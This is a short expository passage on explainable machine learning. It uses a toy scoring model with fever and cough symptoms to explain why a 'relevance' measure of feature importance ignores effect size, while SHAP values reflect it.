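Relevance is also limited because it ignores the size of a feature's effect. If a model adds 80 points for a fever and 1 for a cough, a patient with both scores 81. Both symptoms are needed to guarantee exactly that score, so they are equally relevant. But if the two symptoms are equally common, the fever's SHAP value is 80 times the cough's.
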